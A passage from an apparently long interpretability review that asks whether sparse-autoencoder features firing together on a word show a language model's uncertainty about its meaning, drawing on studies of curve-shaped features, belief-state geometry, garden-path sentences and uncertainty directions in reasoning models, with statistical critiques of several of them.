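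This suggests repeating an analysis with a wider SAE. Clarke and colleagues expect clusters of the red-circle kind to become less common as SAEs widen. Clusters that come from ambiguity might grow, because more meanings would have their own features and several would still have to fire on a pun. But Clarke and colleagues also note that a wide SAE could have a separate feature for the ambiguous use, in which case the mixture would disappear even though the word was still ambiguous. They don't report separate trends for the two kinds of cluster, so we can't tell from the general decline with width which cause is more common.

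The number of active features may also matter. The SAE with the "some of" and "all of" features has about 80 active on the average token. Another SAE for the same layer also has about 16,000 features, but only 22 are active at a time, and the categories in a similar cluster were much more distinct. How much the features mix on "most of" thus depends partly on a setting that researchers choose when they train the SAE.

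### Positions on a curve

Unlike the examples so far, some quantities don't have a single direction in a model, because their values lie along a curve. SAEs often cover such a curve with several features, each active on one stretch that overlaps the next.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They studied how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the current line. Using a dictionary of ten million features, which works much like an SAE, they found ten features for this count. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active.

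At 50 characters, both of these features should fire. Together they narrow down the count more than either could alone, and a different balance between them indicates a slightly different count. The fact that both fire doesn't mean the model is uncertain whether the line is shorter or longer.

The model's average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten feature directions lie close to this curve. To check whether the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the part of its state that represents one count with the average for another. The model then changed its prediction of where the line would break.

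The count is approximate, and classifiers that read it from the state after layer 1 were typically off by about 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the position along the curve as the model's estimate, and the length of the vector within these dimensions, rather than the balance between features, as its confidence. On this interpretation, two features at 0.6 each give the same count as the same two at 0.2 each, but with more confidence. Clarke and colleagues suggest something similar for the days of the week, where the Friday feature fires more strongly on *Friday* than on *Fri*.

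Two features often fire together on a curve because an SAE can then reconstruct the curve with fewer features in total. Suppose a model represents a quantity as a point on a circle of radius one. If only one feature can be active at a time, an SAE needs 32 directions to reconstruct every point with an error of at most 0.1. If two can be active, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two of them.

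The sparsity penalty works against this saving. Halfway between two of the three directions, both features need an activation of 1, for a total of 2, while a single feature pointing in that direction would need only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the usual loss favours covering such a shape with many single directions. In their tests on artificial circles, spheres and helices, standard SAEs used tens to hundreds of nearly identical features with overlapping ranges for each shape.

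In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of overlap in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, for quantities such as temperatures, colours and years. In most of the SAEs, some features respond to a year's last digit and others to its decade, so a feature for years ending in 7 could fire on 1987 together with one for the 1980s. A group of features that fire together can therefore reflect both composition and a continuous quantity.

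The order of the features helps to distinguish a position on a curve from ambiguity. A count of 50 should activate neighbouring features whose ranges include 50. If a model were uncertain whether the count was 20 or 100, the features for 20 and 100 might fire without those for 60. A mixture of distant features therefore suggests competing values rather than a single value in between.

Mixed activation is weaker evidence of uncertainty when a word's senses are closely related. Trott and Bergen describe theories in which a word's meaning varies continuously from one use to the next. If so, a use halfway between two related senses could produce the same mixture of active features as uncertainty about which sense is right. Unrelated meanings, such as those of *bank*, have no halfway point, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

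### Shared subjects and duplicate features

Features can also fire together because they relate to the same subject. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a type of SAE in which each feature has its own timescale. In 512 documents, features formed groups whose members activated near each other far more often than chance, and each group matched a subject, such as sports, clinical studies or family. The other features in a feature's group were more active when the next document was on the same subject than when the subject changed, and this difference lasted for up to 256 tokens.

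In an article about a bank on a river, features for finance and for rivers might both fire on *bank*, even though the sentence makes the meaning clear. If the river feature is just as active on *loan* or *manager* a few words later, it is responding to the article's subject. If it fires on *bank* but not on the words around it, it is more likely to be responding to *bank* itself.

Some pairs of features are near-duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) looks for such pairs among features with the same parent in SAEs for two image models. With one type of SAE, about 1,700 features for CLIP and 700 for DINO had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The paper calls these features potentially redundant, and notes that it is hard to automatically distinguish very similar features from truly redundant ones. Levinson's two features for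 web cookies may be a comparable case in a language model. If both fire on a privacy notice, they indicate the same sense, so researchers should group features by sense before treating mixed activation as a conflict.

### The shape of the co-activation graph

Checking every mixture by hand would be slow, but Clarke has suggested that the links within a cluster might indicate its cause. In clusters that come from composition, one central feature is often linked to all the others, which have few links to each other. The clusters for *of* and for the days of the week have this pattern. In clusters that seem to come from ambiguity, nearly every feature is linked to every other. Clarke mentions the web-link cluster as an exception, because it seems compositional but has no central feature.

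A further difficulty is that a parent feature with several children would also form a hub with spokes. So would a feature for the word *bank* in any sense, together with one feature for each of its meanings. The central feature would fire on every use, and the sense features would rarely fire together, even if the word was ambiguous in the few uses where they did. Features along a curve might instead form a chain, with each linked only to its neighbours.

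Bhalla and colleagues look for a more direct kind of link. Two features may fire together only because both tend to fire with a third, or because two subjects often appear in the same texts. To reduce such effects, they fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_i<j J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The variable s_i is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The term h_i accounts for how often feature i fires overall. After controlling for all the other features, the coupling J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

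The signs of the couplings between features depend on how the SAE covers a curve. The couplings are mostly positive when a small, fixed set of features reconstructs the whole curve, and strongly negative when each feature covers its own stretch with little overlap. SAEs for Llama fell in between, with many partly redundant features and couplings of both signs.

The researchers also compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when the other does) separated the three groups best. The cosine between feature directions failed to separate them, so related features need not point in similar directions.

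When Bhalla and colleagues searched for unknown groups of features in this way, they found one for uncertainty, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. These features represent uncertainty that an author writes about, rather than a model's uncertainty about what a word means.

Couplings don't identify ambiguity either. Features for two senses of a word should mostly exclude each other and have a negative coupling, but so should features for separate stretches of a curve. All these graphs also summarise a whole corpus, so they can't show why two features fire together on a given token. The link between the question feature and the degree feature for *how* is the same whether a particular passage clearly asks about degree or could be read in two ways.

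## When mixed activation would mean uncertainty

Clarke and colleagues hope that mixtures like the one on *how* could show which parts of a prompt are ambiguous, which readings a model gives weight to, and how much weight each gets. For example, they would like to check whether a model has detected that a safety instruction is ambiguous. A mixture can only help if it reflects the right kind of uncertainty, and at least four different things are called uncertainty or ambiguity.

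### Four things called uncertainty

A sentence can be ambiguous without the model being uncertain about its meaning. "He waited by the bank" could describe a riverside or a street, but if "bank" usually means a financial institution in the model's training text, the model may give the riverside reading no weight and answer questions about the scene with confidence.

Sense uncertainty means that the model spreads weight over several readings of a word, which can happen even when the sentence is clear. In "From the roof of the cave hung a sleeping bat", no reader would think of baseball, but a weak model might fail to use the context and give the baseball sense some weight. Despite this uncertainty about the word, the model could still be confident when asked where the bat was, because the answer is the cave on either reading.

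Answer uncertainty is the spread of the model's output over different answers. After "The fair coin landed on", a good model gives heads and tails about equal probability, even though the meaning of every word is clear. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, a long list of random numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched that curve. By then it had identified the distribution, but its predictions were still correctly spread over several hundred numbers.

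Entropy puts a number on this kind of spread:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability of option i. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely, as with the coin. The bell curve has an entropy of about 8.7 bits. Further evidence would not reduce either entropy. The formula also works for readings of a word, so a figure in bits means little unless one knows what the options are.

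Finally, two senses can hold at once. In "The book is heavy and well argued", *heavy* describes the book as an object and *well argued* describes it as a text. Features for both senses of *book* should fire, although the sentence has only one reading and a model could be certain of it. A pun such as "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" does have two readings, but a reader needs both to get the joke.

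### When people rate several senses as fitting

Annotators usually have to choose the one dictionary sense that fits best, which hides cases like *book*. In *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009) instead asked them to rate how well each WordNet sense applied on a graded scale. According to the project's page, *graded sense and usage annotation*, the ratings correlated with earlier annotations, but the way annotators used the senses weakens the case for clear boundaries between them.

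A longer study by the same researchers, *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, collected ratings from several people for each item and kept every individual rating. Averages alone would hide whether the raters agreed. Suppose four people rate two senses of a word from 1 to 5. For one sentence, all four give both senses a 5. For another, two people give 5 and 1, and the other two give 1 and 5. The averages are 5 and 5 for the first sentence and 3 and 3 for the second. Converted to shares, both become 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, even though the raters agree about the first sentence and are split between two readings of the second.

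Feature activations have the same limitation as the averages. Two equally active features could mean that both senses apply or that it is unclear which one does, and there are no individual raters to consult. Graded ratings would still be a fairer standard for judging an SAE, because a test with one correct sense per sentence counts a second active feature as an error even where people would say the second sense fits too.

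### The argument in four premises

To infer sense uncertainty from a mixture of active features, a researcher has to accept four premises:

1. Each feature tracks one reading.
2. A feature's activation rises with the weight that the model gives to its reading.
3. Nothing else explains why the features fire together.
4. Later layers use the mixture as a weighing of readings.

Evidence that features track single senses is better for some words than for others. The features that He and colleagues found for *bug* separate its senses well, but a feature that fires on *cookies* in both senses would produce mixed activation even when the model had settled on one sense.

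Grammar is a useful comparison because the readings are easier to define. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences that lead readers to expect one structure but turn out to have another. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if *the bill* is what the politician signed, or with *was*, if *the bill* starts a new clause. Hanna and Mueller estimated how much each SAE feature in Pythia-70M affected the model's preference between the two continuations.

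Some of the influential features match one reading closely. Features for grammatical objects favour the comma, and features for subjects favour *was*. But most just respond to a particular word. One fires only on *the*, which fits both readings equally well. A feature's influence on the choice between readings therefore doesn't show that it represents one of them, and researchers who label features by their effects could mistake a feature that detects a word for one that represents a reading.

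### Belief states

The best support for the idea that activation rises with the model's weight on a reading comes from models trained on artificial sequences. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated these sequences with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between states that nobody sees and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state. When the next symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule turns the belief state η into

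η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

Each entry of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the new values, and dividing by that total makes them sum to one.

One of their examples endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a new random digit (0 or 1). An observer who joins partway through and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. Both observers give 0 and 1 equal chances as the next symbol, so each has 1 bit of answer uncertainty. But the first has no uncertainty about the hidden state, while the second has 1 bit. An observer's prediction can therefore be spread out whether or not they are sure of the hidden state.

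Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict such sequences. For every input they calculated the correct belief state b, then used linear regression to predict it from the model's vector a:

b ≈ W a + c

In one experiment, the process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The correct belief states form a fractal in this triangle, and the regression recovered it from the transformer's 64-dimensional vectors. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression put every point at the centre, so the fractal came from the transformer rather than from the fitting.

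Another process had 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the model's representations matched the distances between belief states closely (R² of 0.95) and the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The model had kept distinctions that don't affect its prediction of the next symbol but may affect later predictions. Here the regression worked only when it used the vectors from all layers together.

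Other researchers have since extended these results. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads in small transformers carry out a partial version of Bayesian updating, limited by what attention can compute. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its state, at every token, along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The direction changed about once every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on these documents then had to infer the direction from the text alone.

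A linear readout of this transformer's state explained about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² of 0.49). Its top guess was right on 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which also had access to Gemma's probabilities. A transformer trained on documents without the ring, where the direction could jump anywhere, still reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the result may therefore come from recognising the current direction in the recent words, and only a small part from learning which direction tends to follow which.

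### From belief states to word senses

These experiments make it plausible that a language model represents degrees of belief about what lies behind a text. They don't show that it represents word senses this way, or that sense features measure such beliefs.

In each experiment, the researchers already knew the correct beliefs and trained a regression to find them, but nobody knows the correct probabilities for the senses of *how* in a given sentence. An SAE's encoder is also not trained to output probabilities. Shai and colleagues warn that one belief state may involve several features and that several belief states may share a feature.

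In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained SAEs on a small transformer whose correct belief states were known. One feature fired near one corner of a triangle of beliefs, and another fired near the other two corners. The second feature's activation rises when either of two hidden states is likely, so it doesn't measure belief in either one alone.

A weighted sum of two states is not always the state for something in between. In the experiment with random numbers, the model's states for different means lay along a curve. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the state in a straight line from the one for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700, the predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Moving the state along the curve kept the spread much closer to what it should be.

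Shai and colleagues also studied only processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They expect a full belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than a model has, so the model would have to compress it. Uncertainty between two senses of a word might need only one number, but compression might not keep that number separate from everything else.

### A worked example

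Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are directions of length one for two senses of a word, and that the model's state is

x = 10 (p₁ d₁ + p₂ d₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's weights on the two senses and sum to one. A state that is wholly in one sense has a length of 10. Suppose also that the encoder simply projects the state onto each direction, so that the activations are the dot products x · d₁ and x · d₂. A researcher could then divide each activation by their total and calculate the entropy of the result.

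| Cosine between directions | True weights | Activations | True entropy (bits) | Entropy from activations (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 and 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0, with a cut-off of 1.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 and 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 10 and 5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 8.5 and 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The method works when the directions are at right angles, but a cut-off of 1.5, which Clarke and colleagues used for GPT-2, removes the weaker sense and makes a slightly uncertain model look certain. When the cosine is 0.5, a state with no uncertainty produces activations of 10 and 5, which look more mixed than those from a real mixture of 0.7 and 0.3 at right angles.

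A trained encoder can do better than this by reading each sense along a different direction from the one used to reconstruct it. With only two senses, it could cancel the overlap exactly, but with thousands of feature directions in a few hundred dimensions, it can't cancel every overlap. The result then depends on which overlaps training happens to reduce.

We have no strong reason to expect the senses of a word to lie at right angles. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts right angles between a model's beliefs about independent parts of the world, such as, perhaps, a text's language and its subject. But the senses of a word are not independent, because they are alternative values of one variable. In Jerpelea's experiment, the eight original directions were nearly at right angles, yet in the new transformer the average states for neighbours on the ring were more alike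 than those for other pairs. Two senses that often appear in the same texts might likewise end up close together, and each could then raise the other's activation.

The example also assumes that activations are proportional to the weights, which the premise doesn't guarantee. If they rise with the square root of the weights instead, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce activations of about 9.5 and 3.2. Dividing each activation by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the calculated entropy is 0.81 bits instead of 0.47. A researcher could still tell which of two uses is more mixed, but not how uncertain the model is about either.

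Dividing by the total also discards the overall strength of the activations. Activations of 0.7 and 0.3 give the same entropy as 7 and 3, although the weaker pair may be noise. And if a feature's strength reflects certainty, as Clarke and colleagues suggest for the days of the week, a single weak feature could be a sign of uncertainty even though its entropy would be zero.

### Excluding other causes

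The features for "some of" and "all of" fire together on "most of" because its meaning is between the two. This explanation doesn't work for the sentences about the politician. *The bill* can't be both the object of *signed* and the subject of *was*, so the two readings don't combine into a third.

Hanna and Mueller found that features for both readings were active on such sentences. Average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and more than half of the features for each reading fired. They also trained a classifier to read grammatical relations from the model's state, and it too gave both readings some probability. They conclude that the model represents both readings at once.

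This is probably the best case for reading a mixture as uncertainty. But these averages come from the ambiguous sentences, and a feature for subjects might fire a little on any noun. The clear versions can test this. "After the politician rejected the bill" allows only the comma, and "After the politician arrived the bill" allows only *was*. The model's predictions shifted in the right direction for both. If the mixture reflects uncertainty, the features for the excluded reading should weaken too.

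Levinson tried to rule out another cause of mixed activation in Gemma 2 9B, the tiling artifact. In a tiling artifact, several features each cover part of a range of contexts, so their activations look like a mixture even though the strongest feature already contains all the useful information. He grouped SAE features whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional space and fitted a triangle, or a similar shape with more corners, to each group's activity. This gave each token a set of coordinates, one weight per corner, that sum to one. If the mixture matters, the coordinates together should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature does.

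Of 13 promising groups, five passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior of the shape, and two passed in both. Levinson also made three control groups by grouping features at random. According to the paper's text, none of them passed, though one caption mentions a control group that passed in the interior. The best interpretations of the 13 groups concern grammar and style, such as first, second and third person, and none concerns the senses of a word.

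Even passing the test would not distinguish uncertainty from composition. Features for "some of" and "all of" that together represent "most of" should also predict the next word better than either one alone, since "most of" and "all of" lead to different continuations. Levinson doesn't claim to have shown that the model tracks beliefs. He suggests that the 26 features in one of the two groups that passed in both regions may just combine several overlapping distinctions.

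### Both meanings at first

A mixture can also be a temporary stage before one reading is settled. Something similar happens in people. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologist David Swinney played people sentences with an ambiguous word, including one about a man who finds spiders, roaches and other bugs in his room. While listening, they had to decide whether letters on a screen formed a word. Right after hearing *bugs*, they responded faster to words related to either insects or hidden microphones, although the sentence had already made clear that the bugs were insects. Shortly afterwards, they responded faster only to words related to insects.

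Onifer and Swinney (1981) tested whether the more common meaning of a word is accessed first, in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*. They chose words with one meaning that accounts for at least 75% of uses and another that accounts for less than 25%, and wrote sentences that pointed to one or the other. *Cross modal lexical decision* reports that both meanings had an immediate effect in both kinds of sentence. After 1.5 seconds, only the meaning that fitted the sentence still had an effect.

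Some researchers think context already influences how people retrieve a word's meaning, rather than acting only after they have retrieved all the meanings. *Words in context* points to recordings of brain activity in which context weakens the effects of a word's own properties, and in which the effects of context and of those properties have a similar time course. On either account, a meaning can become active briefly without the person ever being in doubt about the sentence.

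Human reaction times are not evidence about what happens in a transformer's layers. But a transformer would also hold several senses early on, because a word's starting vector mixes them according to their frequency before attention adds any context. The layer results from PS-Eval fit this explanation only weakly. Following one token through the layers would help distinguish this early mixing from uncertainty. If the second sense fades after a few layers, the model has probably settled on a reading. A mixture that lasts into the late layers is more likely to reflect uncertainty.

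Mixtures can also be left over from earlier text. Jerpelea points out that the model's state may still contain the previous hidden direction for a few tokens after the direction changes. Similarly, an article that moves from river banks to high-street banks could leave a trace of the river sense. That trace would reflect the previous paragraph, and it should fade over the next few sentences even if they contain no new clue to the meaning of *bank*.

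### What later layers do with a mixture

Even a mixture that tracks the right probabilities might have no effect on the rest of the model. Shai and colleagues used regression to recover belief states from a transformer, but they did not test whether the transformer uses those states to update its beliefs.

Hanna and Mueller did intervene on the features. In sentences like the one about the politician, Pythia-70M normally prefers the comma. When they set the features for subjects to 2.0 and those for objects to zero at the final noun, and also changed the features that mark the end of a clause, the model preferred *was*. The reverse change made the model prefer a full stop in a second type of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", where it had originally preferred *was*. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

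So later layers do respond to these features. But an activation of 2.0 is about five to seven times the average on these sentences, and setting the rival features to zero removes the mixture, so the experiment only shows what happens when one reading is much stronger than the others. To show that the model uses the mixture to weigh the readings, researchers would have to change the balance in small steps, for instance from 70:30 to 60:40, and see whether the probabilities of the continuations shift by a corresponding amount.

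The features in the study also don't account for the model's whole preference. Hanna and Mueller compared the effect of the selected features alone with that of the full model, on a measure where 1 means a perfect match. The selected features scored 3.48 on sentences like the politician's and 0.20 on those like the guitarist's. Other features must therefore oppose the selected ones in the first case and support them in the second, and they could change how a given mixture affects the output.

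Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. A model represents an ambiguity if features for both readings are active. To recognise it, the model would also need a mechanism that treats the readings as alternatives, which it might use to ask for clarification or to understand a joke. They leave open whether models have such a mechanism. Two active features could each raise the probability of words that fit their own reading, and the output would look as if the model had carefully weighed the readings, even though no part of it had compared them.

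Mixed activation may also affect the model's choice of next word without affecting its answers to later questions about the sentence. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma 2 2B complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", in which someone fed the boy, and asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. The model answered 71% of such questions correctly for one type of sentence and 83% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Its answers relied on almost none of the features that had guided its choice between continuations, and changing those earlier features made little difference to its accuracy. Many of the features that most influenced the answers were unrelated to grammar and favoured either *Yes* or *No*.

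## Tests of internal signals of uncertainty

Clarke and colleagues suggested that mixed activation might show a model's uncertainty, but they had no separate measure of uncertainty to compare it with. In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026), an independent researcher working alone, used variation in a model's answers as a separate measure. The study sorted questions by how much the answers varied and then looked for differences in the model's SAE features.

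### Feature rivalry

The model is a version of Gemma 2 2B tuned to follow instructions, and the questions come from PopQA, a large set of short factual questions. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each question and calculated the entropy of their first words, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(1 / ln 20) Σ_w p(w) ln p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of answers that start with the word w. One group has 200 questions with H above 0.7, and the other has 200 with H below 0.5. Harshavardhan calls the groups ambiguous and unambiguous, but "high-entropy" and "low-entropy" describe them better.

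The SAEs cover every second layer from 0 to 24, with 16,384 features each. At each layer, Harshavardhan recorded the activations on the last token of every question, kept 300 of the active features, and correlated every pair across the questions in a group. Two features are rivals if their correlation is strongly negative, so that one tends to be low when the other is high. A group's rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations.

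Harshavardhan proposes that an uncertain model activates competing features that suppress one another. Rivalry between these features was stronger for the high-entropy questions at most layers, but the difference was statistically significant at only two of the 13, layer 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵).

In a second experiment, Harshavardhan tested whether rival features influence the answer by pushing the model's state along the difference between the two feature directions in each of the 20 strongest pairs at layer 10. This changed the output for 20% of high-entropy questions, compared with 14% for a random direction. The difference direction had a larger effect than the random one for 15 of the 20 pairs. That number fell to 14 when the push was twice as strong, and the advantage faded when it was four times as strong.

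The last experiment computed a rivalry score for each question and used it to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a high AUROC doesn't mean the scores are accurate probabilities.

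The rivalry score had an AUROC of 0.689, lower than the 0.808 for a much easier measure to obtain, the probability that the model gave to its top token.

### What the rivalry results measure

The study is about uncertainty over answers. For example, a model that has never learned where an obscure politician was born may give 20 different answers even though every word of the question is clear.

The cut-offs also make the study a poor guide to uncertainty between two senses. If half the answers start with one word and half with another, H is ln 2 / ln 20, or 0.23, which puts the question in the low-entropy group. Four equally common first words give 0.46, and eight give 0.69, which is still below the 0.7 cut-off. First words are also a rough measure of answers, since "Paris" and "The city of Paris" count as different.

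Rivalry is also nearly the opposite of co-activation. If feature A fires on half the questions in a group and feature B fires on the other half, their correlation is −1, the strongest rivalry possible, and they never fire together. A feature for films and a feature for cities could be rivals simply because some questions are about films and others are about cities. If the model were uncertain between two senses and activated both features on the same question, that question would make the correlation less negative.

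The score depends on how often features fire as well. For two on-off features that each fire on a share p of the questions, but never on the same one, the correlation is

r = −p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is −1, but at p = 0.05 it is only −0.05. A group could therefore have a higher rivalry score just because more of its features fire on a large share of the questions.

The tiny p-value at layer 0 is misleading. The significance test wrongly treats the 44,850 feature pairs in each group as independent observations, although each of the 300 features belongs to 299 pairs and all the correlations come from the same 200 questions. With so many pairs, even a very small difference looks significant. The p-value at layer 0 means that when one pair is drawn at random from each group, the pair from the high-entropy group has the more negative correlation about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if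 there were no difference. At layer 12 the figure is about 51%. A fairer test would shuffle the questions between the two groups many times and count how often a difference this large appears by chance.

Harshavardhan interprets the layer 0 result as uncertainty that exists before any attention. But before any attention, the state at the last token would depend only on that token, so it would be the same for every question ending in a question mark. The recorded states must already contain some information about earlier words, so the difference could come from the wording of the questions. PopQA builds its questions from templates, and some templates allow more varied answers than others. A question about who directed a film has thousands of possible first names as answers, while a question about someone's sport has a few dozen likely answers. Comparing high- and low-entropy questions from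 the same template would remove this difference, which remains even though both groups come from PopQA.

Pairs of features that aren't rivals would be a better control for the steering result than random pushes. An SAE's feature directions follow the ways the model's state normally varies, so a push along almost any of them might change more outputs than a random push. The outcome also counts any change in the output, even in wording, so it doesn't show that the model switched from one competing answer to the other. The difference was significant at only two layers, and layer 10, which Harshavardhan chose because it had the largest gap in rivalry scores, was not one of them.

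Harshavardhan used a different measure to predict correctness, because a correlation across questions cannot be calculated for a single question. For each question, the score is the 5th percentile of the cosines between the directions of the 50 most active features. Two features can point in opposing directions without being rivals in the earlier sense, and Bhalla and colleagues found that cosines between feature directions failed to identify related features. The score's AUROC of 0.689 suggests that the set of active features contains some information about whether the answer will be right. But that information might be about the question's topic or template, and leaving out questions with middling entropy probably made the prediction easier.

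### Looking for a feature that represents ambiguity

A model might represent ambiguity without a mixture, using a direction that means "this has more than one reading", whatever the readings are. Such a direction would bring the model closer to recognising an ambiguity, in Hanna and Mueller's sense, than two active sense features would.

A feature from layer 2 of GPT-2 small probably responds to the letters "amb", though GPT-3.5 labelled it "ambiguous words that might have multiple meanings or be related to controversy". The label appears on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and automatic descriptions of them, along with a second one by GPT-4o mini, "the word 'amb' or its variations". The continuations that the feature promotes include *assador*, *ient* and *ulatory*, which complete *ambassador*, *ambient* and *ambulatory*. A few others, such as *uilding*, fit neither label,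 but nothing in the list suggests multiple meanings. GPT-3.5 probably saw *ambiguous* among the feature's examples and described what the word means.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for directions instead of single features in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each of four kinds of uncertainty (ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty), keeping the two prompts in each pair as similar as possible. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. In the ambiguous prompt, "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, and in the clear one, the morning van was. Neither prompt contains a word like *unclear*.

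They subtracted the model's state for the clear prompt from its state for the ambiguous one and averaged the 12 differences. They then put the resulting direction into words with the J-lens, which works like the logit lens but also estimates how the remaining layers would transform the state. In Qwen3.5-27B, *ambiguous* ranked second and *ambiguity* fifth among 248,320 vocabulary items. The best match had a cosine of 0.093, while random directions peaked at about 0.060 and matched only meaningless fragments. The cosines are small, but those two words are unlikely to rank so high by chance.

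The direction is not specific to ambiguity. The pairwise cosines between the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65, while unrelated directions in a space this large would have cosines near zero. At a cosine of 0.6, a state that moves by 10 along one direction also moves by 6 along the other. A monitor based on the ambiguity direction might therefore respond strongly to a question with a missing number. All three directions may partly represent something like "this question can't be answered as it stands".

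For these three categories, Braun and colleagues read the state at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. By then the model may have written that the question was unclear, and the direction could just reflect that text. Testing whether the model detected the ambiguity as it processed the prompt would require reading the state on "it" or soon after. The van example also concerns what a pronoun refers to, which a model may handle differently from the senses of a word.

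### From directions to an uncertainty score

For their main method, Braun and colleagues used published word lists to build a direction for each of four categories. They used the J-lens to find the directions of words that express uncertainty in each category, such as *unclear* and *puzzling*, averaged them, and subtracted the average for words that express certainty, such as *doubtless*. They then adjusted the four directions to be at right angles to one another. This keeps the category scores from overlapping geometrically, but it can't show that the model itself represents the categories separately.

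The final score multiplies two numbers. One measures how well the state at the end of the reasoning aligns with any positive combination of the four directions. The other is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the reasoning. On four benchmarks and three models, the score predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.711, higher than that of any other method Braun and colleagues tried.

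They also checked whether the score merely detects words of doubt in the written reasoning. Counting such words worked much less well than the score. In Gemma 4, 77% of the reasoning texts contained none of the words on the uncertainty list, and the score worked as well on those texts as on the full set. So the alignment adds information that counting these words misses.

But predicting wrong answers tests only the total score, so it doesn't show that the ambiguity score is higher on ambiguous prompts than on difficult ones. Braun and colleagues also plot how the mix of categories changes from token to token. One example is an answer to a question about Hamlet, which includes a statement that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness in the play. Ambiguity is the largest category at *play*, though few readers would doubt what the word means there. Since each category always receives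 a positive share, one of them has to be the largest even on a token where the model isn't uncertain.

In a last test, the researchers added one direction at a time to the model's state. Its answers became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions, so these directions affect what the model writes. Since they come from words like *unclear*, it isn't surprising that adding them produces expressions of doubt. The experiment doesn't show whether an ambiguous word in a prompt would activate them.

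### One neuron for ambiguous questions

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a single neuron can be enough to tell whether a question is ambiguous. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the residual stream vector, not a unit in an MLP layer.

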